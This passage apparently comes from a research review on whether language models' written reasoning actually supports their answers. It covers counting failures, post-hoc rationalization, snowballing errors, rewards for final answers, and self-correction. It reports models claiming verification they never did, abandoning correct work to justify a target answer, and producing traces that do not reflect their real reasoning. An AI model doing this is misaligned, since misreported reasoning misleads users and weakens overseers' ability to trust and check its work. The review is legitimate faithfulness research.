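One model in Dai and Fan's study had a capacity of 119 but gave 36 for a string of 37 items. It wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but its trace contained no counting. Dai and Fan don't name the model, but two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro have a capacity of exactly 119 in their results. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the original reasoning may have included a count that the summary left out. Some other providers in the study also supply summaries, so an unknown share of the traces that show no work may summarize reasoning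 that included it.

In the largest group, with 247 traces, the model counted its own text. It wrote a numbered list of a's and reported the number where the list stopped. That answer is right only if the list is exactly as long as the string in the prompt, and the model can't tell from the items how far into the string it is. One model listed items up to 1,000, then wrote "that was a simulation of counting to 1000" and that it still had to count the actual string. More often, the list stopped at a round number.

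These errors are hard to find from the trace alone. Each line of the list follows from the one before, and the last line may give the same number as the answer. The mistake is the assumption that the list matches the prompt, which a reader can check only by redoing the count from the prompt. Many of these traces are closer to a consistent argument from a false premise than to GPT-4o's rejection of its own correct tally.

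The 95 traces with a wrong final group contain ordinary slips. The model divides the string into groups, handles the full ones correctly, and misjudges how many items are left over. In 56 others, the model correctly reasons that the number of items is one more than the number of commas, but never counts the commas. The valid formula then makes a guess look like a calculation. For example, if the model states that there are 99 commas, it gets a total of 100 items.

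In the last group, some models kept recounting the string until they reached the token limit. Some of these found the right number and then abandoned it. Other models reached a number but gave it only in their reasoning or lost it through a formatting error. Most of these 195 traces therefore had no final answer to defend.

The other three groups contain 502 traces. A reader could not derive the answer from 434 traces overall, and at most 195 of those were in the last group. So at least 239 of the 502 traces, or about 48%, ended on a number that the visible reasoning did not establish. For factual questions in English, Ovalle and colleagues found that only 3% to 13% of wrong answers lacked support.

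The comparison is rough because the two studies used different criteria, but a large difference is plausible. A model that has lost count, unlike one that recalls a fact incorrectly, has no number to reason from and has to get one from somewhere else.

The exact counts also depend on how the classifier interpreted each trace. Distinguishing a check that confirms a number from a real count that contains a slip takes judgement, and Oladri and colleagues found that two judge models could disagree completely about a similar distinction. Dai and Fan checked their quotations against the stored traces and recalculated the totals from the recorded labels, but neither step would correct a wrong label.

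### Right answers without a count

Models sometimes answered correctly even above their capacity. In the traces for 30 of 80 such answers, the model never carried out a count. One model with a capacity of 132 gave up its tally at 93, noted that it could not verify the total precisely, and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was correct.

The model probably had some information about the string's length that did not come from the tally. Anyone who tries many long strings will see some lucky guesses, but a model that had lost count would be more likely to guess 200. Dai and Fan think the model read the number from its internal state rather than computing it in the trace. The answer was correct, but the trace did not support it, so a reader who judged the answer by the trace would have had good reason to reject it.

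The form of the reasoning did not reliably show that an answer was right, either. Below capacity, correct traces were short counts or brief assertions. Several models used the same wording when they counted a string correctly and when they miscounted one a few dozen items longer.

Trace length was slightly more informative. Above capacity, the median correct trace used about 2,100 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,700 for traces that ended in a wrong number and 6,400 for those that returned no number. But harder strings may both take more tokens and cause more errors, and the difference between 2,100 and 2,700 is probably too small to help judge a single response.

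### What the reasoning added

To find out whether reasoning improved the counts, Dai and Fan measured the same models with reasoning turned on and off. After checking how many tokens the models used, they dropped 13 of the 90 pairs of measurements because the provider ignored the setting or the model used no reasoning tokens either way.

Across the other 77 pairs, the median change in capacity was zero, although the models used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The multiple is large partly because a direct answer takes only a few tokens.

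The median change was zero, but reasoning affected some models' answers much more than others'. DeepSeek-V3.2 could count only 12 items without reasoning, but at least 70 with it. Gemma 4 26B could count 83 items without reasoning, but with it, used up its tokens on every string longer than about 40 items. For half the pairs, the change was between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7.

A tight token limit could have held the reasoning models back. In 16 of the pairs, the measurement with reasoning had ended because the model ran out of tokens, so Dai and Fan repeated those measurements with a limit of 32,768 tokens, four times the original. The median change across all 77 pairs rose only from zero to one item. Eight of the 16 models still ran out, on strings of between 40 and 100 items, even though writing out each item once takes only three or four tokens.

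Dai and Fan explain this by what a model can write down. A model can easily write the number 57, but it can't write which of many identical a's the number belongs to, so it has no label to help it find its place when it looks back at the prompt.

They tested this explanation with tasks in which every step has such a label. In one, the model follows a chain of links between words. In another, it starts with a number and applies a list of additions and subtractions. A third gives it the rules of a machine with four states and a list of input words, and asks for the final state. The lengths that two of the models could handle were as follows:

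| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count identical items | 89 | 115 |
| Follow a chain of links | 299 | at least 320 |
| Keep a running total | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| Track a four-state machine | at least 320 | at least 320 |

The tests stopped at 320 steps, so the true limits may be higher. For the same reason, we can learn little from them about a third model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which could already count 352 identical items. It began to fail at the running total after 276 steps, so labelled steps gave it no advantage on that task.

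Another test supports the explanation more directly. Models tracked four objects through a series of swaps, which they could reconstruct by rereading the list. Turning reasoning on improved 12 of 13 models and raised the length they could handle by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting identical items.

Labels also help the reader find errors. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), two small models had to list every city and its score from a passage of about 10,000 tokens, then state how many they had listed. A reader can compare each line of that list with the passage and find a missing or invented city, but can check only the length of a list of a's. Most real tasks are more like the list of cities, so the 62% from Dai and Fan's traces is a poor estimate of how often reasoning in general fails to support a wrong answer.

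### Counting letters one turn at a time

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) found a much clearer benefit from written steps. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Each turn also gave the letter's position, as in "Step 12/40: H". The basic version had 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other.

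The researchers filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply to every letter except the last, so the model saw the whole series before answering. They then collected two answers from the same conversation history, one given directly and one after thinking. The difference between the answers therefore came from what the model did after the last letter, apart from a change in sampling settings for three Qwen models.

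To measure how much each letter influenced the answer, they fitted this equation:

preference = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀*x*₄₀

Here *x*ᵢ is +1 if the letter at position *i* is one of the two targets and −1 if it is the other. The preference is the difference between the model's final scores for the two targets, and *b* is a constant. The weight *w*ᵢ measures how strongly a letter at position *i* moved the preference. A model that counts properly should give every position the same weight.

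The direct answers were about as good as guessing. The last few letters had by far the most influence on them, and those in the middle had little. When the models thought first, the letters had almost equal influence and the correct answer became more probable. The models also used more thinking tokens for longer series, which fits their going through the letters again.

Practice did not have the same effect. In a separate experiment, the models played ten games in a row without thinking and learned after each one whether they had been right. Over the ten games they became more confident, but they assigned less probability to the correct answer and relied even more on the last letter.

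Xue and colleagues also examined some of the traces in detail. The models went back over the letters, wrote down counts, and sometimes checked them. The researchers recorded which earlier tokens the models attended to. While a model was counting, its attention moved through the letters in order. When it gave the final answer, part of its attention went to the counts it had written. In these cases, the written steps seem to have contributed to the answer.

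The numbered turns may explain much of the difference from Dai and Fan's results. A model can write that step 12 was an H and then look for step 13, which it can't do with a row of identical a's. Small errors also matter less in this task, because a model that miscounts both letters slightly can still choose the right one. The models differed too. Those that Xue and colleagues tested use at most 12 billion parameters per token, so larger models may not have the same trouble answering directly.

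The evidence that the answers depended on the written counts is incomplete. Xue and colleagues chose the detailed examples as illustrations, though they say that most of the other traces they inspected looked similar. Attention to a number doesn't prove that the number changed the answer. A model might have built up a count during the conversation and needed the thinking only to make that count usable. Xue and colleagues suggest altering the written counts to see whether the answer changes with them, much as Lanham and colleagues did when they put mistakes into a model's reasoning.

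## Why the steps bend toward an answer already held

In 57 of the traces that Dai and Fan classified, a model named a total before it counted anything and then confirmed that total. The model may have guessed the total from the question alone or taken it from an answer already in the text. Training can also teach a model to write steps that have little effect on its answer. There is evidence for all three causes, but most of it comes from fairly small models, and few of the experiments examined wrong answers that a model went on to defend.

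### First guesses

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, measured what a reasoning model answers without reasoning. They filled the model's reasoning section with a statement that it would answer without thinking more, closed the section, and let the model write an answer. They collected 64 of these first guesses per question, because a model may give different numbers on different tries.

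They then had the model answer normally and measured how far its guesses were from its final answer. For numerical answers, they used the average absolute difference. If half the guesses were 2, half were 3 and the final answer was 3, the distance would be 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, they used the share of guesses that differed from the final answer.

The last column of this table shows how much longer the reasoning was for the half of the questions with the greater distance:

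| Model and task | First guess correct | Correct after reasoning | Extra reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, letter counting | 55.8% | 99.2% | 32.1% |
| QwQ-32B, letter counting | 36.8% | 92.6% | 21.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, letter counting | 17.3% | 73.3% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 23.6% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 73.3% | 32.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 63.3% | 43.1% |

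Harder questions might cause both worse guesses and longer reasoning. To check this, Dang and colleagues measured how much each model wrote before it first reached an answer. Within a task, that length was about the same whether the guesses were close or far off. Most of the extra text came after that first answer, as the model kept questioning it.

For example, in its trace for the strawberry question, DeepSeek-R1 listed the ten letters, numbered three r's, and then objected that it had thought the word had two. It counated again, got three again, and wrote, "But I feel like that's not right." It argued that the word sounds as if it has two r's, and noted in brackets that it was pretending to check a dictionary. At one point it joined "straw" and "berry" into a misspelling with only two r's, but still concluded that there were three. After several more counts it answered 3.

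R1 and GPT-4o both reached a count of 3 that conflicted with a guess of 2, but only R1 kept the count. So a conflicting guess doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, and with R1 it rarely did. R1's most common guess was wrong for 44% of the letter-counting questions, while its final answer was wrong for less than 1%. Its reasoning must therefore have corrected at least 98% of the wrong guesses. The same calculation gives at least 68% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much smaller model trained on R1's outputs.

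To test whether the guesses caused the extra reasoning, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from this smaller model's input as soon as the model first reached an answer. This shortened the reasoning after that point by 31% to 53%, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, though the rise on AIME 2024 was one more problem out of 30.

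The researchers suggest that looking back at the question revives the model's guess. In the letter-counting traces, the model's attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when it wrote words such as "wait". But deleting the question also prevents the model from checking its work against it, which alone could shorten the reasoning.

Their other experiment is more direct, because it changed the guess itself. For each question, they trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement that gave an answer, then asked the question. For comparison, they trained it on statements about other questions. They planted wrong answers where the model's guesses had been close to its final answer, and right ones where they had been far off:

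| Statements used in training | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answer to this question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Wrong answers to other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Right answer to this question | 412.1 | 76.6% |
| Right answers to other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |

A planted wrong guess made the reasoning 28% longer and lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. A wrong guess can therefore cause a wrong answer even when the model reasons at length. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the extra errors were rationalized, because the model might have counted correctly and rejected the result, or it might have miscounted, and both count as errors.

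### Strongly held answers

R1's steps kept producing a different number from its first guess. If a model is biased strongly enough toward an answer, it may never write steps that lead to a different one. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this pattern in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs.

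They took the probability *P*ᵢ that a model gave each of the *n* answer options without any steps, and measured how evenly the model spread its probability:

entropy = −(*P*₁ log *P*₁ + … + *P*ₙ log *P*ₙ) / log *n*

The entropy score is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 if it treats them all as equally likely, so a low score means a strong prior belief. The researchers also had four stronger models read each trace and vote on which option it supported, to separate errors in writing the steps from errors in following them.

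When Mistral-7B answered commonsense questions, stronger beliefs went with shorter traces that contained more arguments for one option and fewer against the others. These traces were also more likely to support the option the model had preferred at the start. Reasoning seldom corrected the model when it was confidently wrong, but its final answer depended more on the quality of the steps when it was less sure.

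These are correlations, and many of them could arise because the model uses the same knowledge for its first answer and its reasoning. A model that has learned that a guitar is for making music will have high confidence, write a short argument and end with the answer it started with, without any bias. The confidently wrong answers are better evidence, but a model with a false belief could also reason from it without bias. The pattern also differs between models. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 71.1% to 69.0% when it reasoned in steps, while OLMo2-7B's rose from 62.3% to 76.6%.

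Wan and colleagues found shorter reasoning when a belief was strong, while Dang and colleagues found longer reasoning when a guess conflicted with the result. Both can be true, because a strong belief may keep a competing answer out of the trace, and a long argument can start only once a competing answer has appeared. The steps might stay consistent with the answer already held by relying on false premises, like the one about Lionel Messi in Cox and colleagues' experiment.

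### An answer stated first

Sometimes the model has already written its answer before it gives any reasoning. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 answered no, although 9677 is prime, and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. The product is actually 9685, and when asked separately about 13, GPT-4 answered that it is not a factor of 9677.

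Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when an early mistake leads a model to make further mistakes that it would otherwise avoid. They tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. They argue that problems such as checking whether a large number is prime need more sequential computation than a model can do before a single token. The model therefore has to guess, and the guess stays in the text while the model writes the explanation.

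ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. The correct answer was the same for every question of a given type, so these scores partly reflect which word each model tended to start with. In separate conversations, ChatGPT recognized 67% of the false claims it had made in support of its wrong answers, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The correct reply to these follow-up questions was "no", so a model biased towards "no" would also have scored well. Still, GPT-4 usually rejected its false factors when asked about them directly.

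Asking for the steps first helped a great deal. Both models solved all the senator questions and made errors on at most 10% of the prime number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still included a false claim that it could recognize as false when checking it separately. A mistake in the middle of the steps can lead to more mistakes, just as one at the start can.

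These models are more than three years old, and reasoning models now write their steps before an answer by default. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a related pattern in long factual answers from newer models, the Qwen3 family. It uses this ratio:

chance of an unsupported claim after an unsupported one / chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one

The ratio rose from 1.28 for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 2.85 for the largest (8 billion). Some of that reflects topics the model knows nothing about, where every claim is likely to be wrong. Among answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. The ratio also rises when a model makes fewer mistakes after a supported claim, so a larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

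Snowballing could explain the strawberry reply if GPT-4o had already given 2 earlier in the conversation, as its phrase "earlier method" suggests. But the text also contained a more recent 3, from the tally. Knowing that a model tends to stay consistent with earlier text isn't enough to predict which of two conflicting numbers it will favour.

### A last line that contradicts the steps

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, created that kind of conflict deliberately. He gave open models word problems from GSM8K together with finished solutions. The steps were correct, but the last line, "The answer is …", contained a wrong number. The models then had to give their own answer:

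| Model | Followed the wrong last line | Answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The comparison between sizes isn't exact, because some of the smaller models saw a more forceful version of the wrong line. With the same milder wording, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The effect shrinks quickly as models get larger, at least in this family.

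Qwen 2.5-3B could use the steps, so an inability to use them doesn't explain the result. When Garcia removed the last line, the model answered 58% of a set of problems correctly, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. But with a forceful wrong line added, it followed that line 87% of the time.

He also combined correct and incorrect steps with correct and incorrect last lines. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy depended mostly on the line:

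| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Incorrect steps | 95% | 2% |

The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when it was the last step, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question. An early wrong answer may do most of its harm by changing the steps that follow, which could explain why it does damage in snowballing but had little effect here. Qwen received correct steps after the heading, whereas GPT-4 had to write its own explanation after saying that 9677 was not prime.

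A model may follow a stated answer because it has learned to treat such answers as authoritative, to complete a familiar format, or to give more weight to recent text. Instruction training can't be the only cause, because a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without it followed the wrong line 90% of the time.

None of these explanations accounts for GPT-4o's reply, since the last number in its tally was 3.

### What this does to corruption tests

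Garcia's results suggest that a test that corrupts part of a finished solution may only find the place where the answer is written.

Corrupting the last third of the GSM8K solutions lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third made no real difference. Most of that drop depended on the line that stated the answer. After that line was removed, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, and corrupting the middle third caused the largest drop, about six points.

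This affects some tests more than others. When Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake, they had the model rewrite the rest of the reasoning, so there was no correct final line to copy. If a test leaves the later text in place, including the original answer, the model may repeat that answer and appear to ignore its reasoning, even if it originally used the steps to reach it.

Garcia also tested how an answer develops as a model writes by stopping Qwen 2.5-3B after each step and asking for the answer immediately. The model was right 1.5% of the time before any steps, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% after a complete solution. It had the right answer after one step on only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, compared with 4.1% for Qwen 2.5-7B.

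If these models had settled their answers before writing the steps, the right answers should have been available much earlier. This counts against the idea that all written reasoning is post-hoc rationalization. But the measure includes only problems that the model eventually got right, so a wrong answer could be fixed from the start without affecting it. The answers to school word problems are also hard to guess, whereas a model can easily guess that a word has two r's.

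### Rewards for the final answer

Many rounds of training with a reward that depends only on the final answer, like DeepSeek's accuracy reward for R1-Zero, could weaken the connection between the steps and the answer.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos. Such questions are often multiple-choice, so a model can earn the reward by choosing the right letter for a bad reason. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reasoning trace agreed with its answer, before and after reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's method of comparing groups of outputs.

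Agreement fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on a mathematics benchmark and from 82.3% to 79.7% on a video benchmark. People who checked 50 responses from each also found declines, from 88% to 82% (three responses) in mathematics and from 86% to 82% (two responses) in video. The drop is plausible but small, and it was measured in one model.

Video-R1-7B, a related model, gave correct reasoning but a wrong answer in 18.4% of its responses on the video benchmark, and faulty reasoning but a correct answer in 2.5%. Reinforcement learning would discourage the sound reasoning in the first group and encourage the faulty reasoning in the second.

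To fix this, Huang and colleagues added a second test during training. After the model had answered, they shuffled the options, gave it the same trace again, and asked for another answer. The model received the largest bonus only if both answers were right. This was meant to reward steps that lead to an option's content rather than its letter.

Agreement between trace and answer rose to 87.5% on the mathematics benchmark and 82.8% on the video benchmark. The video figure is only half a point higher than before any reinforcement learning. Average accuracy was higher than with the ordinary reward, by 1.5 points in mathematics and 2.2 points on video questions.

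In the shuffling test, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more likely to give the same answer after the shuffle on all three benchmarks, from 31.4% to 49.8% on one of them, even as its traces agreed less with its answers. The rate was lower before training partly because many traces ended with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", which points to the wrong option once the order changes, so a model that follows it fails the test however good its reasoning is.

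### Reasoning written backwards

Developers who have many questions and answers but few worked solutions sometimes use a model to write the reasoning that leads from each question to its answer. They can then train another model on that reasoning. The second model has to reason without being given the answer, though its training examples were written with the answer supplied.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the known answer influences such reasoning. One of their measures compares how uncertain the model is about each next token with and without the answer in view:

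trajectory anchoring = average over all tokens of (entropy without the answer − entropy with the answer)

A high value means that seeing the answer makes the text much more predictable. One attempted remedy, tested on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, was to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The instruction reduced the number of words the reasoning shared with the answer but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. The measurements are compatible with that explanation but don't establish it.

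Their own remedy is to have the model first outline the steps in abstract terms, such as "calculate the ratio", without any values, and then fill in the outline. By all three of their measures, this reduced the answer's influence. A model trained to use such outlines scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on reasoning written under the instruction to hide the answer. The result for the simple instruction matters to an overseer because it shows that reasoning can look less like a justification of a known answer while depending on that answer more.

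The results are stranger when the target answer is wrong. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a mathematics problem and a wrong answer, and asked it to write the work of a 12- or 13-year-old whose single mistake led to that answer. They wanted realistic pupil errors for testing tutoring systems.

In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and she has 12 left. Claude set up the equation *x* − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found that *x* = 10. But the target answer was 4, so it added that, since Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4, although there is no 6 in the problem. In another case, Claude correctly reached 18, wrote "Wait, that's not right", and rearranged the calculation to get the target answer, 36.

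Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge". It closely resembles GPT-4o's strawberry reply. A judge model gave the lowest realism score to 23.8% of the 26,584 traces. Traces with broken arithmetic or other implausible errors also got that score, so 23.8% isn't the rate of correct-then-fudge.

The judge also missed some cases. In one trace that passed all the filters, the model correctly calculated that a driver had to average 90 miles per hour for the rest of a journey, but then gave the target answer of 60 on the grounds that the driver had already been travelling at 60.

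These traces show that a fixed target is enough to make a capable model abandon correct work and invent a reason. But the model was following instructions to justify a wrong answer without backtracking. In ordinary use nobody supplies the wrong answer, so the target would have to come from something else, such as a first guess.

Some strong models tended to reach the correct answer when they weren't given a wrong one to aim for. In another test, Ikram and colleagues gave models a pupil's faulty working with the answer removed and told them to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the pupil's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. The smaller gpt-oss-20b reached the wrong answer about half the time.

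### Learning to ignore a written step

Steps can also lose their influence without any reward or supplied target. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models to predict the next token in short chains of arithmetic. A typical example is:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so results wrap around like hours on a clock and −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the model's only written step. In some training examples, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the original problem's final answer. They also corrupted some of the problems themselves.

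A model could learn to calculate the answer from the written step or directly from the problem. To find out which their models had learned, Wang and colleagues changed the number in the step and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed when few training steps contained errors. Above a certain error rate, the models increasingly ignored the step and worked from the problem.

The models learned to use whatever best predicted the final answer. If the written step is wrong in 10% of the examples and the problem is wrong in only 1%, the problem predicts the answer better. But using the step is simpler, because it leaves one operation to carry out instead of two, so the models kept relying on it while errors were rare. When the original problem was more complex, they kept using the step up to a higher error rate.

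With those error rates of 10% and 1%, the same model's answers depended less on the written reasoning step as training continued. The model relied on the step at first, then became very uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed, and finally ignored the step.

Wang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or large language models. Rewards for final answers could create similar conditions, because they favour responses that reach the right answer through a bad step. Whether they favour such responses often enough to have this effect is an open question.

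### Training models to report influences

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained a model to show in its reasoning what influenced its answer. They put a cue in a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and had the model reason and answer. A second model, called the simulator, read the response and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue.

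If the prediction was right, they counted the trace as faithful. If it was wrong, the first model had up to 10 attempts to rewrite its trace so that it stated the cue's influence. They then trained the model towards the good traces and away from the bad ones. Citing the cue every time would not work, because the simulator would then make wrong predictions when the cue had no effect.

To evaluate the results, they used a score that combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone:

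score = √(share detected × share correctly left alone)

A simulator that detects 25% of the influenced answers and wrongly flags 4% of the others would score √(0.25 × 0.96), or 49%. One that flags nothing would score zero, even if cues rarely changed an answer.

Training raised the score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. Neither telling the model how the test worked nor having it reason for longer helped as much. The gain did not extend to cues against an option instead of for it. The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points on more varied changes to a question, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most.

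The method doesn't discourage the model from following a cue. Hase and Potts note that a trained model may be just as deferential to the professor as before. So the training would not prevent a wrong answer, but could help an overseer see where the answer came from. The method is also easiest to apply when the influence is text that researchers can remove. A first guess about the number of r's comes from the question itself, and the 2-point gain suggests that less specific influences are much harder to expose.

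### Demonstrated and inferred causes

The best causal evidence comes from experiments that changed the suspected cause. A planted wrong guess lowered the accuracy of a model that reasoned at length, and a wrong last line changed the answers of many small models. Training on corrupted steps taught tiny models to ignore their written work. The evidence that rewards for final answers weaken the connection between steps and answers is less secure, because it rests on a small change observed in one model. The evidence for confirmation bias is correlational.

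No experiment here follows a model from a first guess to a correct count to an argument against that count, so the explanation of GPT-4o's reply remains an inference. The 2 could have come from a low first guess, perhaps due to a suppressed or unreadable count, or from an earlier answer in the conversation. Either would have given GPT-4o a target like the ones Claude received, but nobody has examined GPT-4o's activations during that reply.

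Researchers could test this account by planting wrong letter counts in a large reasoning model and sorting the traces that end on the planted number. If the model usually misspelled the word or skipped a letter, the guess would be distorting the steps. If it usually counted correctly and then gave reasons to reject the result, the guess would be producing rationalized errors like GPT-4o's.

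## Whether models catch their own errors

In the strawberry conversation, GPT-4o had the right answer but rejected it after first checking it against the number it expected. It corrected itself only when the user asked it to check again. Checking can therefore lead a model to reject a right answer, as well as fail to catch a wrong one.

A model can check its work at several points. While reasoning, it can check a step it has just written and fix any error before later steps depend on it. Once it has an answer, it can review the whole solution, either later in the same trace or when a user asks. Someone can also put the question and the solution into a new conversation, where the model judges the solution as if someone else had written it. The new conversation leaves out everything else the model had written, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

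### Recall and specificity

Recall is the share of wrong answers that such a check flags, and specificity is the share of right answers it does not flag.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. A check with a recall of 0.5 flags 10 of the wrong answers and passes the other 10. With a specificity of 0.95, it passes 76 of the 80 right answers. So 86 answers pass, and 10 of those, or 11.6%, are wrong, down from 20% before the check.

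The checker might share most of the solver's mistakes, for example if the model has learned the wrong spelling it used the first time. If recall falls to 0.1 as a result, 18 wrong answers pass along with the 76 right ones. Of the 94 answers that pass, 19.1% are wrong, so a reader who relies on the check is hardly better off than one without it.

If *w* is the share of all answers that are wrong, the general formula is:

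share of passed answers that are wrong = *w*(1 − recall) / [*w*(1 − recall) + (1 − *w*) × specificity]

The result depends heavily on *w*. If 70 of the 100 answers had been wrong, the first check, with its recall of 0.5, would have passed 35 wrong answers and about 28 right ones. More than half of the answers it passed would have been wrong, even though the check itself was no worse.

A second check helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two checks with a recall of 0.5 err independently, only 5 of the 20 wrong answers pass both, and about 6.5% of the answers that pass are wrong. If every later check repeats the first one's verdict, that share stays at 11.6%. The matching totals in Dai and Fan's counting traces are close to this extreme, because the same model wrote every check after naming the total.

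### Early results

Much of the research on this subject responds to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023). According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), that paper and a related study found that models struggle to verify their own reasoning without an outside signal, such as a test result, and that their attempts at self-correction often make their answers worse. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) gives this finding as one reason for the continuing interest in external critics.

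A second look can lower a model's accuracy even if the model fixes a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. If a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, then fixes a quarter of the wrong ones and spoils a tenth of the right ones, it gains 5 and loses 8, leaving 77 right.

In 2024, Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested models separately on finding errors in reasoning and on fixing them. The models were poor at finding errors but could correct them when told where they were. Samanta and colleagues consider the models' success at correction unsurprising, because continuing from the last correct step takes the same abilities as solving the problem from the start.

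A model can also fix an error without recognizing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) collected wrong solutions to school word problems from three older models. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, but when asked to verify and correct them, it reached the right answer on 43. GPT-3.5 identified 137 of 168 and corrected 45. Presumably Claude solved some problems again and got a different result. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 might have called many of its right solutions wrong too.

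### Checks in the middle and at the end

Reasoning models check their work without being asked, and the timing of those checks matters. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped the links between steps in 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models. The questions came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating topics. Gemini models split each trace into short steps and labelled the links between them, for example whether one step followed from, checked or contradicted another.

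Local checks, in which a model questions a step partway through, occurred 19.1 times per trace on average, compared with 6.1 for global checks, which begin after the first complete answer. When a local check led to an explicit correction, a judge model rated 84% of the new steps correct, compared with 64% of the steps they replaced. The new steps were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%).

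These two ratings can't both be the share of steps that were true, because they add up to 148%. If each correction contradicts one earlier step, at most one of the two is true, so the ratings should add up to no more than 100%. They probably exceed it because the judge saw only the earlier steps that each step relied on, so it could approve a step that followed correctly from a false premise. The improvement is probably real, but 84% overstates how often the corrected steps were true.

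Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most global checks only restated the first answer, right or wrong. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this directly, using 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They had another model mark every place where a possible final answer appeared, and called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection.

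In more than 90% of the reflections, the model either stayed correct or repeated the same wrong answer. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer made up less than 2% in most cases. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Many of these first answers were right, and a good check should confirm a right answer, so the 90% is less damning than it sounds. A more useful figure would be how many of the wrong answers the models corrected. For a model whose first answer is right 70% of the time, a net gain of 3.5 percentage points would equal about 12% of the wrong answers.

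This is consistent with DeepSeek-R1 overcoming its wrong first guesses in letter counting. R1 made those guesses before any reasoning, whereas Kang and colleagues start from the first answer in the trace. In R1's trace for "strawberry", the first count corrected the guess, and the later recounts left the answer unchanged.

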